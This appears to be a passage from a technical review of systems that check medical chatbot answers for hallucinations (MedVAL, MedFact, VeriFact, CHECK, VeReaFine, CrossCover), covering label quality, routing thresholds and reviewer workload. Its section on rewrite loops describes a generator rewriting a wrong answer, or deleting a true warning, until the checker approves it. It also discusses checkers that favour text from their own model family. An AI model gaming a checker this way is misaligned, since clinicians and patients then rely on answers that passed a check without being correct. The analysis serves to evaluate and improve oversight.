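MedVAL trains a model to judge whether a text, such as a summary of a radiology report, is faithful to its source. The model gives each text one of four grades, which physicians helped define.

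| Grade | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review |
| 2 | Low | Expert review is optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review the text |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite the text |

The training has three steps. First, GPT-4o receives a source and produces a damaged text, with instructions to include errors of a randomly chosen severity: 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Each damaged text is paired with a clean version, which GPT-4o writes if the dataset doesn't already contain one. GPT-4o then grades both against the source. If d is the severity requested, c the grade of the clean text and b the grade of the damaged one, a formula measures how well the grades fit the request:

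consistency = 1 − [c² + (b − d)² + (b − c − d)²] / 6.

Aali's team kept the 1,131 of 2,000 examples that scored at least 0.9. They then trained smaller models to reproduce GPT-4o's grades. The best of these that anyone can download is MedVAL-4B, which has four billion parameters.

The filter removes large mismatches but lets small ones through. Suppose GPT-4o is told to add moderate-risk errors (0.67), then grades the result as low risk (0.33) and the clean text as 0. The consistency is 0.96, so the example stays in the training set with the lower grade. The filter also can't detect a mistake that GPT-4o makes both when adding errors to a text and when grading the result.

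The physicians' grades were used only for testing. Training raised the small model's macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the four grades, from 42.8% to 52.7%. When the grades were merged into safe (1 and 2) and unsafe (3 and 4), training reduced false alarms, raising specificity from 64.3% to 75.2%. It did not help the model catch more unsafe texts, as sensitivity went from 85.8% to 83.9%. Most of the test texts came from prompts that asked for errors, so the model may do worse on mistakes that a generator makes without being asked to.

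MedVAL's best-known result, that it performs about as well as a single expert, applies to GPT-4o, not the 4B model. Aali's team used the 90 texts that several physicians had graded and took the majority grade as the standard. For each text, they picked one physician's grade at random, then compared the F1 score of these grades with GPT-4o's. They ruled out a shortfall of more than five points, the threshold they had set beforehand for calling GPT-4o "non-inferior".

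Ninety texts is a small sample, and on two of the six tasks only two physicians took part, so there was no majority when they disagreed. But the comparison favoured the physician, whose own grade counted towards the majority. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o could grade these particular texts about as well as one doctor. It is not evidence that MedVAL-4B, the smaller model a hospital might install, could do the same.

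### MedFact

Chen's MedFact team took 1,321 patients' questions from a Chinese website, had the language model Yi-Large-Turbo answer them, and extracted 7,409 claims. Another model, GLM-4-Long, picked out relevant evidence from web pages and drafted a label for each claim. Two undergraduates with medical backgrounds then reviewed and corrected the drafts.

A third annotator reviewed 200 items from each student to measure agreement, and the kappa was 0.82. That is high, but the students started from the model's draft. If they tended to accept it, as the physicians in Biro's study often accepted faulty replies, the labels contain more of the model's mistakes than you would expect from the kappa. A developer could test this by having clinicians label a few hundred claims without seeing any draft.

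The dataset is also weak training material for a safety check because fewer than 1% of its claims are refuted, which leaves about 46 for training and 15 for testing. A model can hardly learn to recognize contradictions from so few examples, and a single verdict in testing changes the measured sensitivity by nearly seven percentage points. The trained models had F1 scores of 30% to 42% on refuted claims, compared with 84% for people.

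### VeriFact

VeriFact checks statements about a patient against the patient's record instead of a medical knowledge base. It splits a text into statements, searches the record for related facts and uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to give the verdict. Chung's team did not train VeriFact, but used the clinicians' labels to measure its accuracy and choose settings, such as how many facts to retrieve.

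The best-known figure suggests that VeriFact outperforms clinicians. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the version published in *NEJM AI* agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The earlier preprint makes the same comparison with 92.7% for VeriFact, but that figure is for whole sentences, while the 88.5% is for single claims.

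| Statements from model-written summaries | VeriFact and the final label | Two clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

VeriFact's advantage disappears on single claims, and even on sentences the comparison is uneven, because VeriFact's verdicts were compared with the majority label, which is more reliable than one person's opinion, while each clinician was compared with one other clinician. The agreement rates between pairs of clinicians imply that a single clinician matched the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences. These estimates somewhat overstate the clinician's reliability, because her own vote counted toward the majority. VeriFact therefore seems about as good as one clinician on sentences and possibly a little worse on claims.

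Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well VeriFact detects errors, because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported. VeriFact recognised supported statements well but was worse at separating "not supported" from "not addressed", and one of its best versions never used "not addressed" for a sentence from these summaries. The distinction matters to a doctor because a statement missing from the record may be new information, while one that conflicts with the record is probably a mistake.

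VeriFact also treats the record as true. If the false diabetes diagnosis in London had stayed in the patient's notes, VeriFact could have marked "The patient has type 2 diabetes" as supported. Old notes can also contain errors that newer notes have corrected.

In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released 13,070 labelled statements from the final version, along with the clinicians' individual votes, so other developers can test a checker on the statements where all three clinicians agreed.

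### A small trained checker or a large prompted one

Small trained models come close to large prompted ones in most tests. Med-V1, with three billion parameters, averaged 73% accuracy on five datasets, about the same as GPT-5 and other large models (72% to 74%). The same small models scored about 51% before training. On MedFact, the best trained model had a macro-F1 of 44.7%, slightly below GPT-4o (46.5%) and the best prompted model, GLM-4-32B (46.8%). The trained model beat DeepSeek-V3 (37.4%), which is more than 150 times its size. MedVAL-4B scored 52.7%, also slightly below a prompted GPT-4o (54.5%). None of these comparisons include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

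*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compared small trained models with prompted models on 1,752 health claims. BioBERT, a small model trained to output only a verdict, had a macro-F1 of 0.560, compared with 0.450 for the best prompted model. BioBERT saw only the claims, without any evidence, so it probably learned how true and false claims in these datasets tend to be worded. That would not help much with a confident answer about nitrofurantoin, and BioBERT also gives a reviewer no reason for its verdict. When such models also received passages from PubMed, their average score fell from 0.547 to 0.386. It rose to 0.692 when they received the datasets' reference evidence instead, so the PubMed passages were part of the problem.

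A small model costs less overall if a clinic checks many answers. Med-V1 compares one claim with one article at a time, so an answer with 51 claims and ten passages per claim would need 510 comparisons. A developer can run a small model on a single graphics card. Aali's team used one card to train theirs, whereas Chung's team needed four to run VeriFact. But training also costs money, and a clinic that checks only a few answers a day may never save enough to recover it.

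Privacy depends mainly on where the model runs. A hospital can run a small checker on its own computers, but it can also run a large open model there, as Chung's team did. If the best model is only available from an outside company, the hospital can still limit what it sends. *DOSSIER* describes a system in which a language model writes a database query from the medical terms in a claim and the layout of the hospital's database, without ever receiving the record itself. For the nitrofurantoin order, the query could retrieve the latest kidney result, and the doctor could look at the returned rows even if she couldn't read the query.

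A hospital that controls a checker's parameters decides when the checker changes, whereas the company behind a hosted model may update or withdraw it. Even a small change can affect the verdicts. On MedFact, turning on the reasoning mode of one prompted model, Qwen3-32B, lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 42.2%.

Some checks don't need a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and negations in a summary with those in the record. The same input always gives the same verdict, though the rules cover rare conditions less well.

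A hospital with few labels would do best to start by prompting a large open model, without training it, and to use its clinicians' time to build a good test set. Once it has many answers to check, it can train a small model and use the same test set to see whether that model performs worse than the large one.

### Mistakes that the labels pass on

A trained checker learns its labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge. When Aali's team trained GPT-4o on grades that GPT-4o had produced, the model became better at recognising safe texts, but its sensitivity to unsafe ones fell from 83.5% to 79.2%. The drop is small and may partly be chance, but it fits the idea that a model can't learn to detect errors it missed when grading.

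Med-V1's training labels contain mistakes too. For the 100 pairs that people graded, the vote of the three language models matched the final human grade on 74, more than any single annotator did. When the grades were reduced to three verdicts, the vote matched on 87. If the sample is typical, about 195,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs have the wrong verdict. Med-V1 still performed about as well as the large models, perhaps because many of these mistakes are random. Flaws in the tests may partly explain why it did not clearly outperform them. Annotators examined 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors and found some where the verdict was acceptable or the claim itself was faulty.

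Clinicians can also pass their own mistakes on to a checker. If those who label the training data don't know that vaccine guidance has changed, the checker will learn to approve the outdated advice. A test labelled by the same clinicians would then count those approvals as correct.

### Whether a checker favours text like its own

A checker may be too lenient with text from the model it is built on, because the two treat the same claims as true and use similar wording. Kocaman and colleagues list this self-preference among the reasons to rely on physicians, but their study compares generators and doesn't measure the bias.

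VeriFact's results are consistent with it. The same Llama model wrote and judged the summaries, and its verdicts agreed with clinicians' on 88.8% of the claims in them. On claims from human-written summaries, agreement was only 79.2%, even after Chung and colleagues made the task easier by merging the labels "not supported" and "not addressed".

However, the gap can't be used to measure self-preference, because there is a simpler explanation. The doctors who wrote those summaries knew things that were missing from the available notes, so many of their statements were impossible to confirm. Clinicians also agreed with one another less on human-written claims (73.3%) than on model-written ones.

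A similar question arises with MedFact, where the best prompted model, GLM-4-32B, belongs to the same family as the model that drafted the labels. Its lead over GPT-4o was only 0.3 points, which is too small to support a conclusion.

The new VeriFact dataset allows a better test because it contains verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on the same statements. If the Llama models approve more of the false statements in Llama's summaries than equally accurate models from other families do, self-preference is the likely reason. Until someone runs that test, developers can reduce the risk by building the checker on a model from a different family than the generator's.

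### When the generator or the specialty changes

A new generator may make different mistakes from the one whose answers trained the checker. If the old generator often invented drug names and the new one mostly gives wrong doses, the checker was trained on the wrong errors. This risk is plausible, but the tests described here measure it only indirectly. All the answers in MedFact came from one generator, as did all of VeriFact's model-written summaries, so neither tests what happens when a clinic switches generators.

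The best evidence comes from testing a checker on kinds of text it did not see in training. After training, MedVAL-4B improved on two of three such kinds, simplified radiology reports and Spanish translations. On the third, notes written from doctor-patient conversations, its macro-F1 fell from 55.2% to 49.0%. Writing these notes is one of the most common uses of language models in clinics. The labels can also become less certain on new material. In the study by Ji and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o disagreed about most of the claims from Reddit answers.

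A developer should keep some generators and specialties out of the training data, test the checker on them, and report the results for each one separately. An average over all specialties could hide that a checker works in radiology but fails in paediatrics. When a clinic adopts a new generator, clinicians need to label a sample of its answers.

That sample has to be large, because sensitivity is measured only on the wrong answers in it. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten points either way, the developer needs roughly 60 wrong answers. If the generator errs in 5% of answers, clinicians must label about 1,200 answers to find that many. At 2.9%, the lowest rate in NOHARM, they must label about 2,100.

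## Deciding which answers are released, rewritten or sent to a person

After a checker scores an answer, a program or a person must decide what to do with it. In the invented counts used earlier, the checker flags 135 of 1,000 answers. If a clinic blocked all of them, doctors would get no answer about one time in seven, so the clinic also needs milder options.

### Matching the action to the problem

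| Action | When it fits | Example from the bladder infection answer |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No claim has failed | The drug, the dose and the five days are all supported |
| Release with a warning | The sources don't settle a claim, and a mistake would do little harm | No passage links probiotics to nausea from this drug |
| Rewrite and check again | A source gives the correct statement | The label advises taking the drug with food |
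| Ask for a missing fact | The right answer depends on the patient | The doctor hasn't entered a kidney result |
| Escalate | The decision takes clinical judgement | The kidney result is borderline |
| Withhold | A mistake could do serious harm, and no reviewer is free in time | The answer gives ten times the usual dose |

An answer's score alone is a poor basis for deciding what to do with it. The false claim about the empty stomach and the uncovered claim about the probiotic might lower the score equally, but a program can correct the first from the drug label and has no source for correcting the second. If an answer has several problems, the most serious one should determine the action.

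Asking the doctor is the easiest way to catch the error in the original order, because she can look up the kidney result in seconds. But models may not ask on their own. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a framework that raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%.

A clinic can also route answers to different checks. Models that reason at length can take 5 to 10 seconds to respond, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes sending routine requests to a small classifier as emerging best practice. For drug interactions, older software may work better than a language model. In a comparison cited in the same review, standard interaction software found 280 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, and GPT-4 found 80. For interactions that can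 disturb the heart's rhythm, the counts were 85 and 8. Newer models may do better, but a clinic that already has interaction software could run it on every answer that names a drug.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the checker estimates a probability p that an answer is wrong. Let M be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and F the cost of flagging a sound one. Releasing the answer costs p × M on average. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × F, if the reviewer corrects every wrong answer she receives and the time she spends on those doesn't count as a loss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

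p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a clinic decides that releasing one wrong drug recommendation is as bad as 49 needless reviews. It then sends a recommendation to a reviewer if the chance of error is above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%, and releases it otherwise. For a reply about appointment times, a mistake may be only as bad as four needless reviews, which raises the threshold to 20%.

The clinic pays for needless reviews, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error. A clinic that considers only its own costs will therefore set the threshold for review too high.

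The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong answer she receives. If she catches only a share r of them, each flag prevents less harm, and the threshold rises to F / (F + r × M). The physicians in Biro's experiment caught about a third of the faulty drafts. With r at one third, the threshold for drug recommendations rises from 2% to about 6%. An answer with a 4% chance of a serious error would then be released unread, because reviewing it would prevent too little harm to be worthwhile. A clinic that finds this unacceptable needs a better reviewer or has to withhold such answers.

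Many checkers give each answer a score between 0 and 1 that is not the probability that the answer is wrong. If answers with a score of 0.02 are wrong 8% of the time, a clinic that releases answers scoring 0.02 or lower will release some that are much riskier than it intended. Clinicians can test for this by labelling a batch of answers with similar scores as right or wrong and comparing the share that are wrong with the scores.

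### Bounding the error rate with labelled cases

A clinic may find it easier to agree on a tolerable error rate than on how harmful an error is. Conformal methods use that rate and labelled cases to set the threshold. They work even if the scores are not probabilities.

Suppose the clinic wants to release at most 10% of wrong answers, which means a sensitivity of at least 90%. Clinicians collect 99 wrong answers, and the checker gives each a risk score. The clinic sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the tenth lowest as its threshold and releases only answers that score below it.

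If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It scores below the threshold only if it takes one of the first ten places, so the chance of releasing it is 10%. In general, with n labelled wrong answers and a tolerated miss rate α, the clinic sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With fewer than nine wrong answers and a 10% limit, k is zero and the clinic can't release anything.

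At an error rate of 5%, clinicians would have to label about 2,000 answers to find 99 wrong ones.

A related method bounds the share of all answers that are both wrong and released. Clinicians label n answers, sound and wrong together, and the clinic raises the threshold as far as it can while keeping

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where m is the number of wrong answers below the threshold. With 1,000 labelled answers and a limit of 1%, m can be at most nine. The limit applies to all answers, including the ones the clinic holds back. If the clinic releases only half of its answers, up to 2% of the released ones may be wrong.

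Meeting the bound does not show that a checker is good, because one that assigned scores at random would also release only 10% of wrong answers. The random checker would release only about 10% of sound answers too. A better checker lets the clinic release more sound answers under the same bound.

The 10% is also an average over the sets of 99 wrong answers that could have been used to set the threshold. Another set would have given a slightly different threshold, and the true miss rate at any one threshold could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The 10% is averaged over patients as well, so if a fifth of the wrong answers concern children, a clinic could miss 5% of the errors about adults and 30% of those about children and still meet the limit.

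The argument depends on the new answer being equally likely to take any place in the order, which statisticians call exchangeability. This condition fails when the questions change. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold on questions about infections and then opens a heart clinic, which soon accounts for half of the wrong answers. If 60% of the heart clinic's wrong answers score below the threshold, the overall miss rate is 35%, because half of the errors are missed at a rate of 10% and the other half at 60%. A new generator or a new guideline can have the same effect. The threshold and the stated limit stay the same, so the clinic gets no warning.

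A clinic can also break the condition by how it collects labels. Reviewers mainly see answers that the checker has flagged, so their corrections include few wrong answers with low scores, and a threshold based on those corrections will be too high. The clinic has to label a random sample that includes released answers. If the labellers overlook an omission, the bound will not count that error.

### CHECK

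*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a complete routing design. CHECK combines a database check with a classifier that uses no database, and it sends an answer to a person if the two disagree.

For the database check, a language model first judges whether the database supports a statement, then separately judges whether the database contradicts it.

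| Supported? | Contradicted? | Database verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact |
| No | Yes | Hallucination |
| No | No | Coverage gap |
| Yes | Yes | Judgement error |

A judgement error may mean that the database contradicts itself. A single question about whether the statement is true could hide that.

The classifier looks for signs that language models would be unlikely to produce the answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. CHECK runs the finished answer through five models and records the probabilities each model assigns at every step. It then calculates two main kinds of measure from these probabilities.

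The first is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens:

H = −Σ p × log p.

If a model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each of the four 25%, the entropy is 1.39. High entropy suggests that the model's answer is a guess.

The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities Q of one model are from the probabilities P of another:

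D = Σ P × log(P / Q).

If both models give "oral" 90% and "intravenous" 10%, the divergence is 0. If the second model reverses these figures, it is about 1.76. A large divergence suggests that one model assigns a high probability to an answer that the others assign a low probability.

CHECK summarises these measures over the whole answer. Three standard statistical classifiers, combined by a fourth, then turn the summaries into a probability of hallucination. This method can't catch a falsehood that all five models learned from the same bad training data, because every model will give it a high probability. The risk is greater because three of the five are versions of Llama and a fourth, Nemotron, is built on Llama. The database check is meant to catch such falsehoods, including the planted ones that Alber and colleagues studied.

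| Database verdict | Classifier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | CHECK confirms the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | CHECK marks it as a hallucination, and a second model can help the generator rewrite it |
| Hallucination | Fact | A person reviews it, because the models may share a false belief |
| Fact | Hallucination | A person reviews it, because the reasoning may be faulty |
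| Coverage gap | Either | The classifier's verdict applies, and a person confirms it |

The published list has no rule for judgement errors. Sending these errors to a person makes sense, since CHECK is meant to escalate whatever it can't resolve.

The first row shows the main danger to patients. All five models would probably rate the nitrofurantoin order as likely, so CHECK would confirm it without anyone looking at the kidney result.

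#### Where the 0.3% came from

Garcia-Fernandez's team tested the database check on 100 randomly chosen clinical trials. They had Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, answer 15 questions about each trial, such as who could enrol and what the main result was. The model received the trial's title alone, the full raw record from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, or a structured summary of that record.

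| Given to the generator | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The generator hallucinated in 31% of answers without sources, 3.6% when given the raw record, and 0.3% when given a summary containing the answers. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues credit CHECK with the reduction from 31% to 0.3%, but the fall came from the material the generator was given, and the checking removed none of these errors. The experiment is good evidence for giving a generator well-organised sources, but it doesn't show how many errors CHECK would catch in answers written without them.

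The 0.3% also depends on the judge. The judge compared the answers with the same database of summaries that the generator had used, so an answer that repeated a mistake in a summary would count as a fact. The same Llama model wrote and judged the answers, and a Llama model also wrote the summaries. Three scientists reviewed some of the judge's verdicts, and people scored a sample of the summaries, but neither step checked all 1,500 answers.

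One sample text from the team's summarising program shows how a mistake could get into the database. It describes a trial in 11 children with brain tumours, with no comparison group, as "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of an experimental treatment. A trial of that size and design can't do that. If the database contained that sentence, an answer that repeated it would pass the check.

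#### What the classifier learned

The classifier learned from the judge's labels, so it inherits the judge's mistakes. On clinical trial answers held back from training, it reached 91% accuracy. About four in five of those answers were facts, so calling every answer a fact would have scored about 80%. Given one hallucination and one fact, the classifier scored the hallucination higher about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95).

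These results may overstate how well the classifier detects falsehood. The generator wrote the training answers from either a summary or a title. Most of the facts came from answers written from a summary, and most of the hallucinations came from answers written from a title. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the detailed style of answers written from a summary, even if it had learned little about whether an answer is true.

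The team also had people review 20 coverage gaps, the ten that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely. The classifier was right on 19, but these are the easiest cases, and a clinic would mostly need help with the ones in between. Many of the low-risk answers were true statements that the judge had failed to find in the database, so a person should review a coverage gap before anyone rejects the answer.

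The AUC was 0.96 on a collection of disease descriptions, and the accuracy was 98.4% on simulated medical conversations. In both tests, GPT-4o had written the false texts on request by altering correct ones. The rewriting may have left traces that ordinary mistakes don't have. GPT-4o itself reached 96.2% accuracy on the conversations when the researchers asked it five times whether a text contained a hallucination and took the most common answer.

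The most useful evidence for routing comes from GPT-4o's answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which researchers sorted by the classifier's risk score. Among the 30% of answers with the lowest risk, more than 96% were correct, compared with 70% to 87% in the riskiest 40%, depending on the group. The score is therefore useful for ranking answers, but these figures are not enough to establish that the safest group would meet a 2% threshold.

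GPT-4o then answered the riskiest 40% of questions 12 times each, and the majority answer counted. Overall accuracy rose to 92.1%. The team describe this as a gain of five percentage points, but step-by-step reasoning had already raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.7% to 90.9%, so the targeted repeats added only 1.2 points. The comparison did not include the same repeats on a random 40% of questions, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from selecting the riskiest ones.

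### Rewriting until the checker approves

Rewriting saves the reviewer time if a program can repair the answer without her. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriting loop built from two small language models, a generator with seven billion parameters and a checker with eight billion.

The system retrieves ten passages, and the checker keeps the relevant ones. If these don't contain enough to answer the question, the checker writes a new query for what is missing. There are at most three rounds of retrieval. The generator then drafts an answer from the passages the checker kept. The checker labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported, and the generator revises the answer using the list of unsupported claims and the same passages.

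The loop stops when the checker finds every claim supported or when the loop reaches its limit. The algorithm allows one rewrite, although the description of the experiment mentions a limit of two iterations. At the limit, the system returns the latest draft even if some claims are still unsupported. That is reasonable in a competition, where a blank answer scores nothing, but a clinic should withhold such a draft or send it to a person.

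Phasook and colleagues entered VeReaFine in a competition with 500 questions and reference answers prepared by experts. They compared it with its generator alone and with a medical model of 32 billion parameters. In one task, the systems had to identify the steps in a faulty chain of reasoning. VeReaFine identified 75.1% of the steps, compared with 50.8% for the generator alone and 82.6% for the larger model. On short answers, it covered more of the reference answer than the generator alone but less than the larger model.

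The comparison can't show that checking and rewriting helped, because the generator alone also lacked retrieved passages. The competition allowed only three entries, so the team did not test retrieval without the checker. The measures also reward covering the reference answer, so a system could score higher while still adding false claims.

The loop's main risk is that it rewrites a wrong answer until the checker passes it. Suppose a checker misses the error in 20% of wrong drafts, each check is independent, and no rewrite fixes the error. The wrong answer would pass within two attempts 36% of the time and within five attempts 67% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some rewrites fix the error, so these figures overstate the risk. But each extra attempt still gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. VeReaFine's checker also ran at a temperature setting of 0.7, which makes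 its output partly random, so it could reject a sentence once and accept the same sentence the next time.

A rewrite can also pass by becoming less useful. If the checker rejects "take it on an empty stomach", the generator could write "take it as directed", which is harder to contradict but leaves out the advice to take the drug with food. The generator could also delete the sentence, which is worse when the unsupported claim was true. If the search misses the passage about a serious side effect, the loop may remove a correct warning, and a checker that judges only the claims an answer contains will then approve the shorter answer.

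Phasook's team argue that another round of correction can't make an answer less factual, as long as the checker's corrections do no harm on average. In the example of the deleted warning, the correction does harm. A developer can limit the damage by allowing only one rewrite, comparing the old and new versions for lost warnings, and using a different checker for the final text. If the first draft contained a dangerous dose, a person should see both versions even if the rewrite passes.

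### A checker from another company

Clinics that use commercial chatbots usually can't build CHECK or VeReaFine into them. In November 2026 MDCalc, a company known for its medical calculators, launched CrossCover, which works from outside the chatbot. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a layer between the clinician and the chatbot. It removes information that identifies the patient from the outgoing question, and a feature called CrossCheck compares the answer with established medical evidence to catch hallucinated guidance.

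A checker from a separate company has some advantages. The company that sells a chatbot has a reason to keep warnings rare, because they make its answers look unreliable. A company that sells only the checker doesn't have that reason, although it may be tempted to show more warnings than necessary to prove that the checker is useful. A clinic could also keep the same checker when it changes chatbots, though it would have to test the threshold again.

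MDCalc argues on its blog that a language model sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, and that it can make serious mistakes in tasks as simple as calculating a risk score. These mistakes are also among the easiest to catch. In another post, a trainee doctor applies the Canadian CT Head Rule to a 65-year-old man after a fall and concludes that he needs no scan. The rule counts an age of 65 or over as a high-risk sign, so a program with the rule's criteria could detect her mistake without interpreting any prose.

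The main disadvantage is that an outside checker may receive only what the doctor typed, without the rest of the patient's record. Removing identifying details could also remove useful information. One US standard for anonymous health data requires removing exact dates, and without dates a checker can't tell whether a kidney result is from last week or last winter.

Yesil gives no figures on how many errors CrossCheck catches, and notes that its effectiveness depends on the medical databases it uses. Health systems are still debating whether to buy such a layer or build the check into their record software. Building it in is better suited to errors like the nitrofurantoin order, because the record contains the missing fact.

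Some critics reject both options. Lange warns in an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive that when clinicians use AI to check AI, "the field ends up cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". This objection is strong when the checker relies on what it learned in training, since two models can make the same error. It is weaker when the checker has to quote a drug label, although the checker can still misinterpret the label or fail to find the right passage.

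Chatbot makers are adding their own checks. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a feature of OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service for clinicians, that grades each paper cited in an answer on a scale from A to D. An A means rigorous systematic reviews, and a D can mean animal or laboratory data. The feature skips simple requests such as definitions. The grades help doctors decide how much weight to give a paper, but they don't show whether the answer describes the paper correctly or whether the advice suits the patient.

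### Warnings that clinicians learn to ignore

If an answer is released with a warning, no reviewer has to read it, but the warning works only if the clinician pays attention to it. Clinicians pay less attention when most warnings turn out to be wrong, a problem called alert fatigue. Doctors already dismiss many of the drug interaction warnings in their prescribing software.

With the checker from the earlier example, a doctor who asks 100 questions a week gets about 13 or 14 warnings, of which four are correct. A generator that makes fewer errors lowers the share of correct warnings further, so the checker will seem less reliable to her even though it has not changed.

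Alert fatigue also changes the threshold calculation, which assumes that the reviewer reads the hundredth warning as carefully as the first. In an invented example, the checker catches 80% of wrong answers and she heeds 90% of its warnings about them, so she corrects 72% of the errors. The clinic then lowers the threshold and the checker catches 95%, but the extra false alarms lead her to heed only half of the warnings, so she corrects about 48%. A more sensitive checker can therefore leave more errors in use. When setting the threshold, the clinic has to count a false alarm's effect on her attention to later warnings, as well as the minutes she spends reading it.

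One remedy is to interrupt the clinician only for serious problems. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied graded alerts at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, used a language model to check clinicians' decisions rather than another model's answers. It read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to open, and red for advice the clinician had to look at before going on.

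The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of visits that independent physicians rated, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The result suggests that busy clinicians will act on a model's warnings if few of the warnings interrupt them. The study can't show how much the colour grading contributed, because no group received the same alerts without colours.

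The clinics also worked to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts. Colleagues coached them in using the tool, and managers tracked how often visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. A clinic that installs a checker for chatbot answers could similarly count how often doctors follow advice that still carries a serious warning. A high count could mean that doctors have stopped reading the warnings or that the warnings are usually wrong, and a clinician would have to read a sample of the answers to find out which.

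## Comparing the designs on missed errors, workload and delay

A clinic can use a human reviewer alone, a checker model alone, or both. With both, the reviewer either reads only the answers that the checker flags or reads every answer and sees the flags. A worked example with invented numbers makes these four designs easier to compare.

### Ten thousand answers under four designs

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers a month, 300 of them harmful. The checker has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The reviewer takes two minutes per answer and catches 40% of harmful answers unaided, slightly more than the physicians in Biro's experiment did. She catches 60% of the harmful answers that the checker has flagged, because she has a reason to look harder.

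The checker flags 255 of the 300 harmful answers and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones. About one in five of these 1,225 flags is correct.

In the formulas below, N is the number of answers and H is the number of harmful ones. The checker has sensitivity s and specificity c, so it flags F = s × H + (1 − c) × (N − H) answers. The reviewer catches a share u of harmful answers unaided and a share f of the harmful answers that the checker flags, and takes t minutes per answer.

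| Design | Harmful answers released | Sound answers withheld | Reviewer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | H × (1 − u) = 180 | 0 | N × t / 60 = 333 |
| Checker withholds what it flags | H × (1 − s) = 45 | (1 − c) × (N − H) = 970 | 0 |
| Reviewer reads only flagged answers | H × (1 − s × f) = 147 | 0 | F × t / 60 = 41 |
| Reviewer reads everything and sees the flags | H × [s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × (1 − u)] = 129 | 0 | N × t / 60 = 333 |

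Withholding releases the fewest harmful answers because nobody has to recognise the error after the checker has flagged it. But it leaves 1,225 questions, about one in eight, without an answer, and a clinician will have to deal with most of them. Answering a question can take longer than reviewing a model's answer. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text about jaw joint disorders and 5.1 minutes to review a model's draft. At 18.5 minutes each, the 1,225 questions would take 378 hours, which is longer than reading all 10,000 answers. Most doctors' questions need less work than a patient leaflet, but the workload for withholding is still higher than the zero in the table.

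A reviewer who reads only the flagged answers catches more harmful ones than if she reads everything unaided, and takes about an eighth of the time. She sees 85% of the harmful answers and catches 60% of those, which is 51% of the total, compared with 40% when she works unaided.

If the reviewer also reads the other 8,775 answers, she catches 18 more harmful ones and spends another 292 hours, or about 16 hours for each additional harmful answer. A clinic might spend that much time checking chemotherapy doses but not advice on colds.

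In both combined designs, the checker flagged most of the errors that remain. The reviewer approves 102 harmful answers despite the flag. If better explanations raised her catch rate on flagged answers from 60% to 80%, she would approve 51 fewer. If she instead read every unflagged answer perfectly, she would remove at most 45 errors.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table gives the average number of harmful answers released after each change.

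| Changed assumption | Reads everything | Checker withholds | Reads only flagged | Reads everything, sees flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 45 | 147 | 129 |
| 30 harmful answers instead of 300 | 18 | 4.5 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| Checker's sensitivity is 26% | 180 | 222 | 253 | 164 |
| Flags don't help the reviewer (f = 40%) | 180 | 45 | 198 | 180 |
| Reviewer catches 10% of what the checker misses | 180 | 45 | 147 | 143 |

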